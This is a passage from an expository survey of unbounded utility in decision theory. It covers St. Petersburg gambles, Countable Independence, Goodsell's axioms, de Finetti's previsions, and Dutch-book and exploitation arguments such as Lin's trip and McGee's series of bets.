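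An agent's beliefs rule out some utility functions whenever it gives positive probabilities to infinitely many incompatible propositions E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. If the utility of each Eₙ is 1/P(Eₙ), so that a proposition with a probability of one in a million has a utility of one million, then each proposition contributes 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite. This applies to every agent that satisfies Bolker's axioms, because in an atomless algebra we can always find such a list by splitting the sure proposition in two, then splitting one of the parts, and so on.

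If only finitely many incompatible propositions have positive probabilities, every utility function fits, because expected utility is then a sum of finitely many terms. According to Cassese, utility is bounded in Savage's theory because there are infinitely many disjoint non-null events and the ranking includes every act. Wakker points out that both conditions together also bound utility in Fishburn's version of a related theory by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which the outcome of an act is a lottery.

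Likewise, no unbounded utility function fits every set of beliefs, because its outcomes can always be used as prizes in a St. Petersburg gamble. A bounded utility function does fit every set of beliefs.

In Jeffrey's theory, redescribing the agent can turn some unbounded utility functions into bounded ones, but it can't do this for a utility function that fails the test. Suppose the agent gives flip n a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and a utility of 2ⁿ. To make the utilities bounded, Bolker's formula multiplies each probability by c2ⁿ + d, for some positive c and d. The new probability of flip n is then c + d2⁻ⁿ, which is more than c for every n, so the new probabilities add up to infinity instead of 1.

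### Mixing and learning

A utility function that fits an agent's beliefs is of little use if it stops fitting them as soon as the agent learns something. Most ordinary changes of belief preserve the fit.

Suppose a utility function is integrable under two sets of probabilities, and the agent thinks each set has some chance of being right. The expected absolute utility under the mixture is the average of the two expected absolute utilities, weighted by those chances, so it is also finite. For example, if utility is 1.5ⁿ and the agent is equally confident in the fair coin and the biased one, its expected utility is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. The same is true of a mixture of any finite number of beliefs.

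This is enough for the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, because they involve only finite mixtures. For any unbounded utility function, the set of all lotteries for which it is integrable contains every finite mixture of its members, and ranking these lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. The set includes every simple lottery, so any other utility function whose expected value gives the same ranking can differ only in its zero and unit, and must therefore also be unbounded.

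Learning is also safe, provided that what the agent learns had a positive probability. When the agent learns E, it drops every possibility in which E is false and divides the remaining probabilities by P(E). So

expected |u| after learning E ≤ (expected |u| before) / P(E)

For example, suppose the agent has a utility of 1.5ⁿ and learns that the first ten flips of the fair coin all came up tails. The probability of that was 1 in 1,024, so the agent's expected utility can rise from 3 to at most 3 × 1,024 = 3,072. It actually rises to 3 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 173. A longer run of tails can make the expected utility as large as we like, but it always remains finite.

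The proviso about positive probability is needed because learning a proposition with zero probability can make a finite expected utility infinite. Suppose an agent with a utility of 2ⁿ doesn't know t, the chance that the coin lands tails on each flip. The agent is certain that t is between 0 and ½, and its probability density for t is 4(1 − 2t), which falls to zero at ½. Given t, the gamble has an expected utility of 2(1 − t)/(1 − 2t). Multiplying this by the density gives 8(1 − t), and integrating from 0 to ½ gives an overall expected utility of 3. However many practice flips the agent watches, its expected utility will stay finite, because every sequence of results had a positive probability. But if it learned that t was exactly ½, which had zero probability and so isn't covered by the inequality, it would be facing the St. Petersburg gamble.

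A countable mixture can have infinite expected utility even when each of its outcomes has finite utility. Suppose that for every positive whole number k there is an outcome worth 4ᵏ, and the agent gets outcome k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Each outcome contributes 4ᵏ × 2⁻ᵏ = 2ᵏ, and 2 + 4 + 8 + … is infinite. If utility has no upper limit, there are always outcomes worth at least this much. So if a set of lotteries includes every sure thing and every countable mixture of its members, utility must be bounded, a result that Wakker traces to a proof by Grandmont (1972).

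Some countable mixtures preserve the fit, though. If the probability of outcome k is 4 × 5⁻ᵏ instead, the expected utility is 16. A countable mixture preserves the fit if the expected absolute utilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture, have a finite sum.

### A one-in-a-trillion doubt

The agent that is certain the coin lands heads two thirds of the time values the St. Petersburg gamble at 4. Now suppose it is only almost certain, and gives a probability of 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion, to the coin being fair. The expected utility becomes

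(1 − 10⁻¹²) × 4 + 10⁻¹² × (1 + 1 + 1 + …)

which is infinite. Nothing changes if the doubt is a trillion times smaller. The set of beliefs that fit an unbounded utility function therefore has a strange shape. A finite mixture of beliefs inside it stays inside, but the slightest admixture of the wrong belief from outside takes the agent out.

Yet the infinity comes entirely from prizes that the agent will almost certainly never win. If the game stopped after a trillion flips, the possibility of a fair coin would add just 1 to the agent's expected utility. An agent that thinks the game must stop by then can put a finite value on it, while one that thinks it might go on forever can't. Observing their behaviour wouldn't help us much to tell them apart, because they will agree about nearly everything that is likely to happen in the next trillion flips.

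An agent who assumes that every real game has a limit must also give long games low enough probabilities, or the expected utility of playing will be infinite. Suppose a fair coin decides the prize, and the agent is certain that the game stops after some number of flips, N, but doesn't know N. A game that stops after N flips has an expected utility of N, so the expected utility of playing is the expected value of N. If the probability of each N is 2⁻ᴺ, the game is worth 2. If the probability is proportional to 1/N², longer games are still less likely than shorter ones, and every possible game has a finite value. But the expected value of N is infinite, because multiplying N by 1/N² gives 1/N, and the sum of 1/N over all N is infinite.

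Christiano thinks that avoiding the problem this way has a serious drawback, because the agent can't have preferences about the unlimited game even in a thought experiment. However improbable a game with a limit is, the agent can still value it and compare it with other games. But the agent must give the unlimited game a probability of exactly zero, so it can describe that game but can't rank it. Few people are that certain about anything that isn't a matter of logic, and a universal prior is designed to avoid such certainty about computable hypotheses.

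### Infinitely many options

An agent whose utilities fit its beliefs may still have no best option. Suppose a genie asks the agent to name a whole number k and promises to give it something worth k. If the agent believes the genie, every answer has a finite value and the agent can compare any two answers, but there is always a better one. No expected utility diverges, because no lottery is involved. Wakker's theory always allows a menu like this if utility is unbounded above, because his list of acts includes every sure outcome.

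Bounded utility doesn't guarantee a best option either. If the genie instead offers utility 1 − 1/k for naming the number k, a larger number is still always better. But if the agent names 1,000, no larger number would have given it even 0.001 more. With the first genie, there is no limit to how much more it could have gotten, whatever number it names.

Such a menu can cause a problem if the agent can choose at random. Suppose the genie offers utility 4ᵏ for naming the number k. The agent could flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and then name the number of flips. The expected utility of this plan is 2 + 4 + 8 + …, so the agent has built a divergent lottery out of options with finite values. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can't give positive probability to meeting such a genie and following the plan. It may therefore have to be certain about its own behaviour as well as about what others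 can offer it.

Jeffrey's theory also restricts what the agent can expect to do when it isn't choosing at random. "I name 1", "I name 2" and so on are incompatible propositions, so the sum of each one's probability times its utility must be finite. With the genie that offers k, the agent can think it will name k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, but not with a probability proportional to 1/k². It has to think it is unlikely to name very large numbers, although it prefers larger ones. Wakker's agent has no probabilities for its own acts, so his theory doesn't restrict what it expects to do, but his list still has to leave out the plan with the coin.

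## Keeping lotteries of infinite expected utility in the ranking

An agent with unbounded utility can satisfy Bolker's axioms only if it is certain that it will never face a St. Petersburg gamble. Some philosophers find this certainty unreasonable but don't want to bound utility either. They keep divergent lotteries in the ranking and give up some rule that holds for finite lotteries. They then have to explain where these lotteries rank.

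A useful test is to compare the St. Petersburg gamble S, which pays 2ⁿ units of utility if the first heads comes on flip n, with S + 1, the same gamble plus one unit of utility whatever happens. S + 1 is surely better, but comparing their expected utilities doesn't show why, because both are infinite.

### Infinite and hyperreal values

The obvious remedy is to drop continuity and allow values greater than every real number. A single infinite value isn't enough, because the agent would be indifferent between S and S + 1, as under Kennaway's axioms. The hyperreal numbers avoid this because they follow the same rules of arithmetic as the reals, so if H is an infinite hyperreal, H + 1 is larger than H, and 2H is larger still.

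An infinite sequence of real numbers can represent a hyperreal number. If we stop S after 1, 2, 3, … flips, its expected utilities are 1, 2, 3, …. Let H be the hyperreal that this sequence represents. The sequence for S + 1 is 2, 3, 4, …, which represents H + 1. Since H + 1 is greater than H, the hyperreals correctly rank S + 1 above S.

However, S can't be worth H. As Russell and Isaacs argued using the example of true love, S ranks above everything finite and below everything infinite, so an outcome with a utility of H, or even H/2, would be better than S. Every value in any number system is either no better than some finite payout or better than all finite payouts, so no value is right for S.

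Sometimes no available outcome is exactly as good as a lottery, but for a harmless reason. To someone who values money linearly, a bet that pays a dollar if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar. No coin has that value, but we can imagine one. Russell and Isaacs's Extended Outcome Principle requires that we be able to add imaginary outcomes until every lottery is exactly as good as some outcome, while the enlarged ranking still satisfies ordinary independence and still counts any improvement in a lottery's prizes as an improvement in the lottery. S violates this principle because no imaginary outcome could be exactly as good as S.

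Russell and Isaacs prove that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies the Extended Outcome Principle if and only if it satisfies Countable Independence, the rule that improving the parts of an infinite mixture improves the whole. If Countable Independence holds, the lotteries can serve as the imaginary outcomes. The agent ranks a lottery over lotteries by multiplying out the probabilities, and Countable Independence ensures that replacing a prize with a better lottery always improves the whole. Conversely, the Extended Outcome Principle rules out any lottery that is better than all its possible outcomes, and so rules out the endless doubling needed to build one.

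Hyperreal numbers can still rank lotteries, provided that no outcome has an infinite value. H and H + 1 then give only the lotteries' positions in the ranking. But an expected utility normally also measures how good an outcome would have to be to match the lottery. Demski's suggestion that an agent could have hyperreal expected utilities therefore works only if those numbers are not also taken to be the values of equally good outcomes.

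### Infinite utilities without unbounded ones

Russell proves, without assuming continuity, that a complete and transitive ranking of all countable lotteries satisfies Countable Independence if and only if lists of real numbers between −1 and 1 can represent it. Each outcome has a list, and a lottery's list is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' lists, calculated separately for each place. The agent ranks lotteries by the first place where their lists differ, as a dictionary orders words. Lists can be infinitely long, and can continue with further places after an infinite series of them, but two different lists always have a first place where they differ.

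Maggie considers the aquarium infinitely better than the park, and lists of two numbers are enough to represent her preferences. The aquarium gets (1, 0), the park gets (0, 1) and staying at home gets (0, 0).

| Lottery | Aquarium | Park | Home | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | 90% | (0.10, 0) |
| B | 9% | 91% | 0% | (0.09, 0.91) |
| C | 10% | 50% | 40% | (0.10, 0.50) |

Maggie prefers A to B because of the extra 1% chance of the aquarium, although B guarantees her an outing. She prefers C to A because C gives her the same chance of the aquarium and also a chance of the park.

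Her utilities include an infinite difference, but she can double a chance only a limited number of times. Starting with a 1% chance of the park, she can double it six times, to 64%. She can then move to something infinitely better, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of the aquarium, and double that 29 times without exceeding 100%. Smaller starting chances allow more doublings, but never infinitely many. If we added outings worth 2 parks, 4 parks, 8 parks and so on, the second number in their lists would have to grow without limit, and no change of scale could keep it between −1 and 1.

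The limit applies even to numbers that only break ties. Suppose the outcomes have the lists (1, 1), (½, 2), (¼, 4), (⅛, 8) and so on. The first number always takes priority and never exceeds 1, so no endless series of these outcomes doubles in value. But a 2/3 chance of (¼, 4) with a 1/3 chance of (1, 1) averages (½, 3). A 4/7 chance of (⅛, 8) with a 3/7 chance of (1, 1) averages (½, 5), and similar mixtures average (½, 9), (½, 17) and so on. Since their first numbers tie, the mixtures are ranked by their second numbers, and a St. Petersburg gamble can use them as its prizes.

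Countable Independence also excludes an endless series of outcomes each infinitely better than the last. A lottery that gave all of them some chance would be better than any of them, because even a tiny chance of one outcome would outweigh getting the previous one for certain. In this case it doesn't matter how fast the probabilities fall. Countable Independence does allow an endless series in the other direction. An agent may care about tomorrow's happiness only to break ties about today's, about the next day's only to break ties about tomorrow's, and so on, but it can't treat each day as infinitely more important than the one before. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising and offer no intuition in its favour, only the argument that leads to it.

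Russell therefore separates two easily confused problems, Pascal's wager and the St. Petersburg gamble. In Pascal's wager, any chance of an infinitely good afterlife outweighs every finite consideration. Countable Independence allows such preferences, but it excludes the St. Petersburg gamble with or without continuity. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover had suggested that dropping continuity might deal with that gamble, but Russell considers this a mistake.

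### Comparing lotteries without pricing them

An agent can choose between options just by comparing them, so perhaps S doesn't need a value. *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) describes Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory, which compares two options by the expected difference between them. Suppose one option pays 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails, and another pays 6 on heads and 2 on tails. The differences are 4 and −2, which average 1, so the first option is better. If the same flips determine S and S + 1, the difference is always 1, so S + 1 is better.

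If S and S + 1 depend on separate coins, Colyvan's theory doesn't rank them. Either gamble may pay far more than the other, and the possible gains and losses from choosing S + 1 over S both have infinite expected size, so the difference between the two payoffs has no expected value. The theory doesn't even rank two tickets for S as equally good if they depend on separate coins.

A gamble has what Kenny Easwaran calls a weak expectation of v if, over enough independent plays, the average payout is almost certain to be as close to v as we like. Every gamble with a finite expected utility has a weak expectation, and so do some others. One is the Pasadena game, the gamble that wins 2ⁿ/n on odd flips and loses 2ⁿ/n on even ones, whose sum depended on the order of its terms. Its weak expectation is about 0.69. Neither S nor S + 1 has a weak expectation, because the average payout tends to keep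 growing the longer we play, so weak expectations can't rank them. The weak expectation of the difference between their payouts ranks them correctly if they use the same coin, but not if they use separate coins.

Christian Tarsney relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of utility, it has at least as great a chance of exceeding that level, and for some level it has a greater chance. S + 1 dominates S. For example, S + 1 is certain to pay more than 2, while S has only an even chance of doing so. This holds whether or not they use the same coin, because stochastic dominance depends only on the probabilities of the payouts.

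But dominance alone can't rank S against a sure 3, because S is more likely to exceed 3 but less likely to exceed 2. Tarsney answers that an agent is usually very uncertain about the value of everything else in the world. Adding this same uncertainty to both options can make one dominate the other, even if neither did before. This recovers many ordinary judgements about expected value, but may still leave small chances of enormous prizes unranked.

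### Goodsell's axioms

Goodsell wants a complete ranking that keeps as much of the usual theory as possible. Options assign outcomes to infinite sequences of coin flips, and every real number is the utility of some outcome. The axioms require the ranking to be complete and transitive, to satisfy Savage's P2, and to place a stochastically dominant option above any option it dominates. They imply that two options are equally good if they give every outcome the same probability, and that the agent ranks simple lotteries by expected utility.

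Together, these rules settle more comparisons between lotteries than dominance alone. For example, they rank S above any sure amount, because S dominates a truncated version of itself whose expected utility is higher than that amount.

The price is the Countable Sure Thing Principle, under which an option that is better given every answer to some question is better overall, even if there are infinitely many answers. Consider three ways to play the St. Petersburg game with a single series of flips:

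- Late ignores the first flip and starts the game with the second.
- Early starts with the first flip.
- Swapped also starts with the first flip, but treats heads as tails and tails as heads on that flip only.

| First flip | Next heads | Late | Early | Swapped | Early + Swapped − 2 × Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 flip later | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Heads | 2 flips later | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
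| Heads | n flips later | 2ⁿ | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |
| Tails | 1 flip later | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Tails | 2 flips later | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Tails | n flips later | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 | 2 |

All three pay 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼ and so on, so for Goodsell they are equally good. But suppose the agent learns only that the next heads came n flips after the first flip. Late then pays 2ⁿ for certain, and Early is an even chance of 2 or 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is worth 2ⁿ + 1. Early is better by exactly 1 whatever n is, so by the Countable Sure Thing Principle it should be better overall. (Christiano's first proof uses the same trick.)

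Anyone who keeps two St. Petersburg gambles on separate coins in a complete ranking has to reject the Countable Sure Thing Principle, even if they deny that gambles with the same probabilities are equally good. Once the agent learns what either gamble pays, it prefers the other, so the principle would make each strictly better than the other.

Goodsell proves that the other axioms are consistent without it. The proof replaces every payout above a cap t with t and every payout below −t with −t, so every lottery has a finite expected utility. One lottery is at least as good as another if its capped expected utility is at least as high for every t above some level. With a cap of 1,024, S has a capped expected utility of 11 and S + 1 has one just under 12, and the gap approaches 1 as the cap rises.

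This method leaves some pairs unranked. Kennaway's excluded gamble, which wins 2ⁿ on odd flips and loses 2ⁿ on even ones, is worth 2/3 with a cap of 2, 1/3 with a cap of 4, 2/3 with a cap of 8 and so on. It is therefore better than 0 and worse than 1, but its capped value alternates between above and below ½. Goodsell ranks it against a sure ½ using an ultrafilter, a device from set theory that specifies which sets of caps are decisive. Different ultrafilters can give different answers, and the axioms don't determine which one to use.

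The axioms can even leave open whether a gamble is better or worse than every outcome. Suppose a gamble wins 2ⁿ or loses 2ⁿ, each with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Its gains and losses are symmetric, but the axioms don't require it to be worth 0. If we let the cap on gains rise faster than the cap on losses, the gamble ranks above every outcome, and if we do the opposite, it ranks below every outcome. Suitable caps can also make it exactly as good as any outcome we choose. All these rankings satisfy the axioms.

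Even when a lottery's expected utility is finite, the axioms don't guarantee that the agent values it at that amount without an extra assumption. A lottery that pays n with probability 2⁻ⁿ has an expected utility of 2, but its capped expected utility is always less than 2, so an agent with the ranking described above prefers a sure 2. Another ranking that satisfies the axioms treats the two as equally good. Goodsell thinks we should be wary of adding expected utility as an axiom, because the natural argument for it relies on adding up infinitely many parts at once, as the Countable Sure Thing Principle does. Needing the extra assumption is a disadvantage compared with the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, where the axioms imply expected utility for infinite disjunctions as well as finite ones.

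Goodsell also considers three symmetry principles. The ranking of two options shouldn't change if we add the same amount to every payout of both, or if we multiply every payout of both by the same positive number. It should reverse if we turn all gains into losses and all losses into gains. The principles are consistent with the axioms, but none of them follows from the axioms.

The table shows how each approach handles the test pair.

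| Approach | S and S + 1 on the same coin | S and S + 1 on separate coins | A comparison it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative expectation (Colyvan) | S + 1 is better | Unranked | Two tickets for S on separate coins |
| Weak expectation (Easwaran) | Unranked, unless applied to the difference | Unranked | S and S + 1 themselves |
| Stochastic dominance alone | S + 1 is better | S + 1 is better | S and a sure 3 |
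| Goodsell's axioms | S + 1 is better | S + 1 is better | The gamble that wins or loses 2ⁿ, and a sure 0 |

The last entry is different from the others. An agent that satisfies Goodsell's axioms does rank that pair, but the axioms don't determine how.

### De Finetti's fair prices

The statistician Bruno de Finetti based his theory on prices. An agent's prevision for a gamble is the price at which the agent would buy or sell any multiple of it. The agent's previsions are coherent if no finite set of these trades would cost the agent at least some fixed positive amount in every state. De Finetti proved that previsions for gambles with bounded payouts are coherent if and only if they are expected values under some finitely additive probability function.

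Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extend this theory to unbounded payouts in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. If a gamble is worth more than any finite amount, the agent must be willing to buy it at every finite price but doesn't have to name a selling price. To compare two gambles, the agent considers the prevision of their difference. The difference between S + 1 and S on the same coin is 1 in every state, so S + 1 is better.

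Their main example uses the three gambles in the table of flips, with a separate coin in place of the first flip. Early and Swapped together always pay exactly 2 more than two tickets for Late. The previsions of (Early − Late) and (Swapped − Late) must therefore add up to 2, so they can't both be 0. This means a coherent agent can't be indifferent among the three gambles, even though each prize has the same probability in all three.

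If the agent treats heads and tails alike, each difference is worth 1, so Early is exactly as good as Late with an extra unit of utility. This means that a ticket for S is as good as a ticket for S + 1, provided the flips are connected in the right way. Goodsell rules this out, because S + 1 stochastically dominates S however the flips are connected.

The conflict also arises for biased coins. Seidenfeld and colleagues construct similar sets of gambles for coins that land heads with probability 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. They then extend the result to any lottery over whole numbers in which large numbers are at least as probable as they would be for some coin. They use only countably additive probabilities, so the conflict doesn't come from finite additivity.

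A similar problem affects Cassese's bubbles, which de Finetti's theory also allows. Let X be the gamble that pays n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and suppose the agent again values it at 3 instead of 2. Let W₁ pay n + 1 if another fair coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and let W₂ do the reverse. Both give every payout the same probability as X does. But W₁ and W₂ together always pay n + 2, which is 2 more than X, so their values must add up to 5 and they can't both be worth 3. If the agent values all three gambles equally, that value must be 2.

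One continuity rule would exclude the bubbles by requiring that if a series of smaller gambles approaches a gamble from below, their prices approach its price. This rule still allows infinite previsions, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom excludes. But their axiom allows bubbles, and requiring both would bound utility again if the agent must rank every lottery. De Finetti also didn't want to require the first rule, because it excludes probabilities that are only finitely additive.

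### Are preferences about lotteries at all?

Each prize has the same probability under Early, Late and Swapped, so the three are the same lottery. But the agent described by Seidenfeld and colleagues prefers one way of playing this lottery to another, so its preferences aren't a function of probability and utility. If that agent is rational, preferences among lotteries can't be basic, and we would have to describe its options as Savage did, by the prize they give in each state.

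This would also undermine Christiano's first proof, which treats the improved lottery as L because it has the same probabilities. An agent whose preferences depend on states can accept that each replacement is an improvement but deny that the result is the same option. De Finetti's theory is therefore one way to follow Christiano's suggestion and stop ranking lotteries.

The case for coherence is that swapping one thing for another equally good thing should make no difference. An agent that owns Early and Swapped and trades each of them for Late ends up exactly 2 worse off, however the flips turn out, so it seems wrong for the agent to consider both trades neutral. Goodsell studies a more general principle, Addition Invariance, which says that X is at least as good as Y exactly when the gamble X − Y is at least as good as 0. This principle is attractive because it implies Savage's P2 when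 combined with a few weak axioms, and because it guarantees that adding the same amount to every payout of two options doesn't change their order.

But it assumes that the agent can always add and subtract options. You may be able to go swimming or shopping, but have no option whose value is certain to be the sum of theirs. Goodsell considers restricting the principle to cases where such sums exist, but the weaker principle doesn't imply P2 in full.

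The more serious objection is that it seems irrelevant which flips decide the prize. Early and Late differ only in whether the game starts with the first flip or the second, and a player who didn't know which game it was playing could never tell from its winnings, however often it played. Goodsell concludes that no longer valuing such gambles equally is probably too great a concession. Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that concession in de Finetti's theory, but they aren't satisfied with the theory as it stands and hope for one between Savage's, which bounds utility, and de Finetti's, which allows bubbles.

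## Whether agents with unbounded utility can be exploited

An agent that includes St. Petersburg gambles in a complete ranking must violate the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The main reason to think this irrational is that such an agent can follow its preferences at every step and still be certain to end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

### Lin's trip to Long Beach

Russell and Isaacs illustrate this with Lin, who values every extra dollar equally, so her utility has no upper limit. She owns ticket A for a St. Petersburg gamble with prizes in dollars. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 plus ticket B, for the same gamble with a different coin, in exchange for ticket A. The round trip costs $50. If Lin goes and swaps, she will have an equally promising ticket and an extra $50, so she sets out.

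On the doorstep, she checks her phone and sees that ticket B's first heads came on flip 4, so it pays $16. Swapping would now get her $116, but ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite amount. So she keeps ticket A and goes home $50 poorer.

Ticket B was bound to pay some finite amount, and Lin would have kept ticket A whatever the amount was, so she wasn't unlucky. One plan dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and may turn out better. Staying at home dominates going and not swapping, but Lin's preferences lead her to go and not swap.

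The story doesn't depend on Lin considering the two tickets equally good. If she wouldn't give up ticket A for ticket B and $50, she must prefer ticket A and $50 to ticket B, and the story works with the tickets swapped. It does depend on her having a complete ranking. Colyvan's relative expectation theory doesn't rank the two tickets, so it gives her no reason to make the trip, though it doesn't require her to stay at home.

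### The principle Lin violates

The Countable Sure Thing Principle applies to questions with a finite or infinite list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true and each of which has positive probability. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given every answer, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better given some answer, it is strictly better overall.

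Before Lin knows when the coin for ticket B first lands heads, she prefers ticket B plus $50 to ticket A. But given any answer, she prefers ticket A.

If we allow only finite lists of answers, the principle is essentially Savage's Sure Thing Principle, and a common argument for that principle is that agents who violate it choose dominated plans. Allais's tickets provide an example. Suppose an agent has an option that pays $2,400 on 34 of the 100 tickets and nothing on the other 66. Like many people, it prefers an option that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets and nothing on the rest, so it pays $1 to switch. It then learns whether its ticket is one of the 34. If it is, the agent would rather have $2,400 for certain, so it pays another $1 to switch back and ends up $2 worse off than if it had never switched. If its ticket is one of the other 66, it ends up $1 worse off.

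Lin's problem has the same structure, except that her question has infinitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs point out that this is normal, because people don't look out of a window with a finite list of everything they might see. They direct their argument at people who accept Savage's principle for this kind of reason. It has less force against someone who thinks the common choices in Allais's example are rational.

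### Paying to avoid information

If Lin had predicted her own behaviour, she would have stayed at home. So Russell and Isaacs change the story to exploit an agent that thinks ahead. In the new version, the owner of ticket B will visit Lin unless she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. If they meet, he will tell her what ticket A paid and offer to swap tickets if she gives him $100.

| Story | Plan | What Lin ends up with |
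|---|---|---|
| Lin travels | Stay at home | A |
| Lin travels | Go and swap | B + $50 |
| Lin travels | Go and keep ticket A | A − $50 |
| The other owner travels | Pay to avoid him | A − $50 |
| The other owner travels | Meet him and swap | B − $100 |
| The other owner travels | Meet him and keep ticket A | A |

Lin knows that once she hears what ticket A paid, she will want to swap, because any finite payout is worth less to her than a St. Petersburg ticket whose payout is still unknown. If she meets him, she will end up with ticket B and $100 less. She would rather have ticket A and $50 less, so she pays $50 to avoid him. But she would certainly have been $50 better off if she had met him and kept her ticket.

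She has paid $50 to avoid learning something. The statistician I. J. Good proved that, under suitable conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to do this.

Lin also can't rely on good advice. Suppose a friend with the same beliefs and values has seen what ticket B paid, and may only tell her what to do. He will tell her to keep ticket A, however much B paid. A friend who has seen only what ticket A paid will tell her to swap, however much A paid. Lin can predict both pieces of advice before anyone flips a coin.

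### McGee's infinite series of bets

In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee showed how to exploit an agent with unbounded utility without giving it a St. Petersburg ticket. He used a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent finds attractive individually but that together guarantee a loss. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* gives the following version, with payoffs in units of utility. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails.

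| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first toss is heads | 3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 12 if it is on toss 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 32 if it is on toss 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 80 if it is on toss 4 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … |

In all other cases, the bet is void. Bet 3, for example, has an expected utility of −12 × ¼ + 32 × ⅛ = 1. But an agent that accepts every bet is certain to lose 1 overall. If the first tails is on toss 3, it loses 1 on bet 1, wins 32 on bet 3 and loses 32 on bet 4.

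An agent that stops after n bets loses 1 unless the first tails is on exactly toss n, in which case it gains (n + 1)2ⁿ − 1. With ten bets, it has 1 chance in 1,024 of gaining 11,263, and otherwise loses 1. Each further bet makes the prize larger and moves it to a less probable toss. The expected utility of the first n bets is n, which grows without limit, but an agent that accepts all the bets loses 1 however the tosses land. McGee concluded that "no rational plan of action is available".

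Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reply with a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve can take as many as she likes, but she has to leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever other pieces she takes, she does better to take piece 1 as well. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and might as well have the extra apple. The same is true of every other piece, but taking them all is worse than taking none.

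If Eve had finitely many choices, one combination would be best, and it would include every piece worth taking regardless of her other choices. With infinitely many, she has no best combination, because she can always add one more piece to any finite number. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an agent facing infinitely many choices doesn't always have to choose the dominant option in each one. McGee's bettor should therefore consider whole sets of bets and accept some finite number of them, although, as with the genie, a larger finite number is always better.

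In *Trust in Bayes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the same answer and adds that bounding utility wouldn't remove the underlying problem. Suppose an agent can't get more utility than a dollar would give it. Someone offers to exchange its 50 cents for 75 cents tomorrow, then the 75 cents for 87.5 cents the day after, and so on. If the agent always accepts, it never gets any money. A commenter objects that an agent that discounts future rewards would eventually refuse to wait. Discounting solves the problem of endless delay, but it doesn't help Eve, who makes all her choices at once and whose utility can be bounded.

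Suppose Eve has to decide about one piece at a time, can't commit herself to a plan, and is sure that taking a piece won't affect her later choices. Arntzenius and colleagues accept the harsher conclusion that she should then take every piece, and so lose the garden. They compare her to an infinite group of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Each adviser is right to recommend taking it, although the combined result is terrible.

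### Why this reply doesn't save Lin

Russell and Isaacs accept that a dominated choice can be excusable when every choice is dominated, as in Eve's case. They deny that this excuses Lin, because each story gives her only three plans, and when she travels, no plan dominates staying at home.

Arntzenius and colleagues also argue in defence that a series of choices can lead to ruin even when nothing is wrong with any of them. This fits the time-slice view of rationality, on which the rules of rationality apply to an agent at a single time, not to its choices at different times taken together. On this view, Lin at home and Lin on the doorstep are like the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who both do badly even though each chooses sensibly.

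Russell and Isaacs reply that this has nothing to do with infinity. If it excuses Lin, it also excuses the agent that pays to switch back and forth between Allais's options, and we lose one of the best arguments for Savage's principle. They also doubt that the objection must involve choices at different times. Before leaving home, Lin already approves of swapping overall but disapproves of it given each possible payout of ticket B. Arntzenius himself later argued that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision.

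This reply shows that an argument against Lin succeeds if and only if an argument against ordinary violations of expected utility theory does, but it doesn't show that either succeeds. Russell and Isaacs say they don't know what to think, partly because some of the preferences that lead to trouble seem perfectly reasonable.

### Whether commitment helps

Lin would avoid a dominated plan if she could commit in advance. In the first story, she could commit to swapping no matter what she learned. In the second, she could commit to keeping ticket A.

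MichaelStJules (2022), in *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, compares this with Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver will rescue a traveller in trouble only if he expects her to pay him afterwards. She does best if she can commit to paying, although once she is safe she would rather keep the money. If agents need commitments for other reasons, needing them for St. Petersburg gambles may not be a decisive objection to unbounded utility. But MichaelStJules considers commitments messy and risky, and thinks bounded utility is a cleaner solution.

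Russell and Isaacs call commitment "giving up", because decision theory would then guide Lin only in choosing a plan. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines the more general claim that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves. He argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

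These commitments are also difficult to keep in practice. If ticket B pays $2, Lin has to trade a ticket that she values above any finite amount for a total of $102. Eve's commitment has to be extremely reliable too. If she commits to stopping after a million pieces but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she is virtually certain to take infinitely many.

### Which agents this argument applies to

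Lin violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle because her tickets have infinite expected utility, not simply because her utility is unbounded. Suppose an agent's utility is integrable for two options, X and Y, which means that both have a finite expected absolute utility. Suppose also that its probabilities are countably additive, and that E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on are the possible answers to a question. The law of total expectation is

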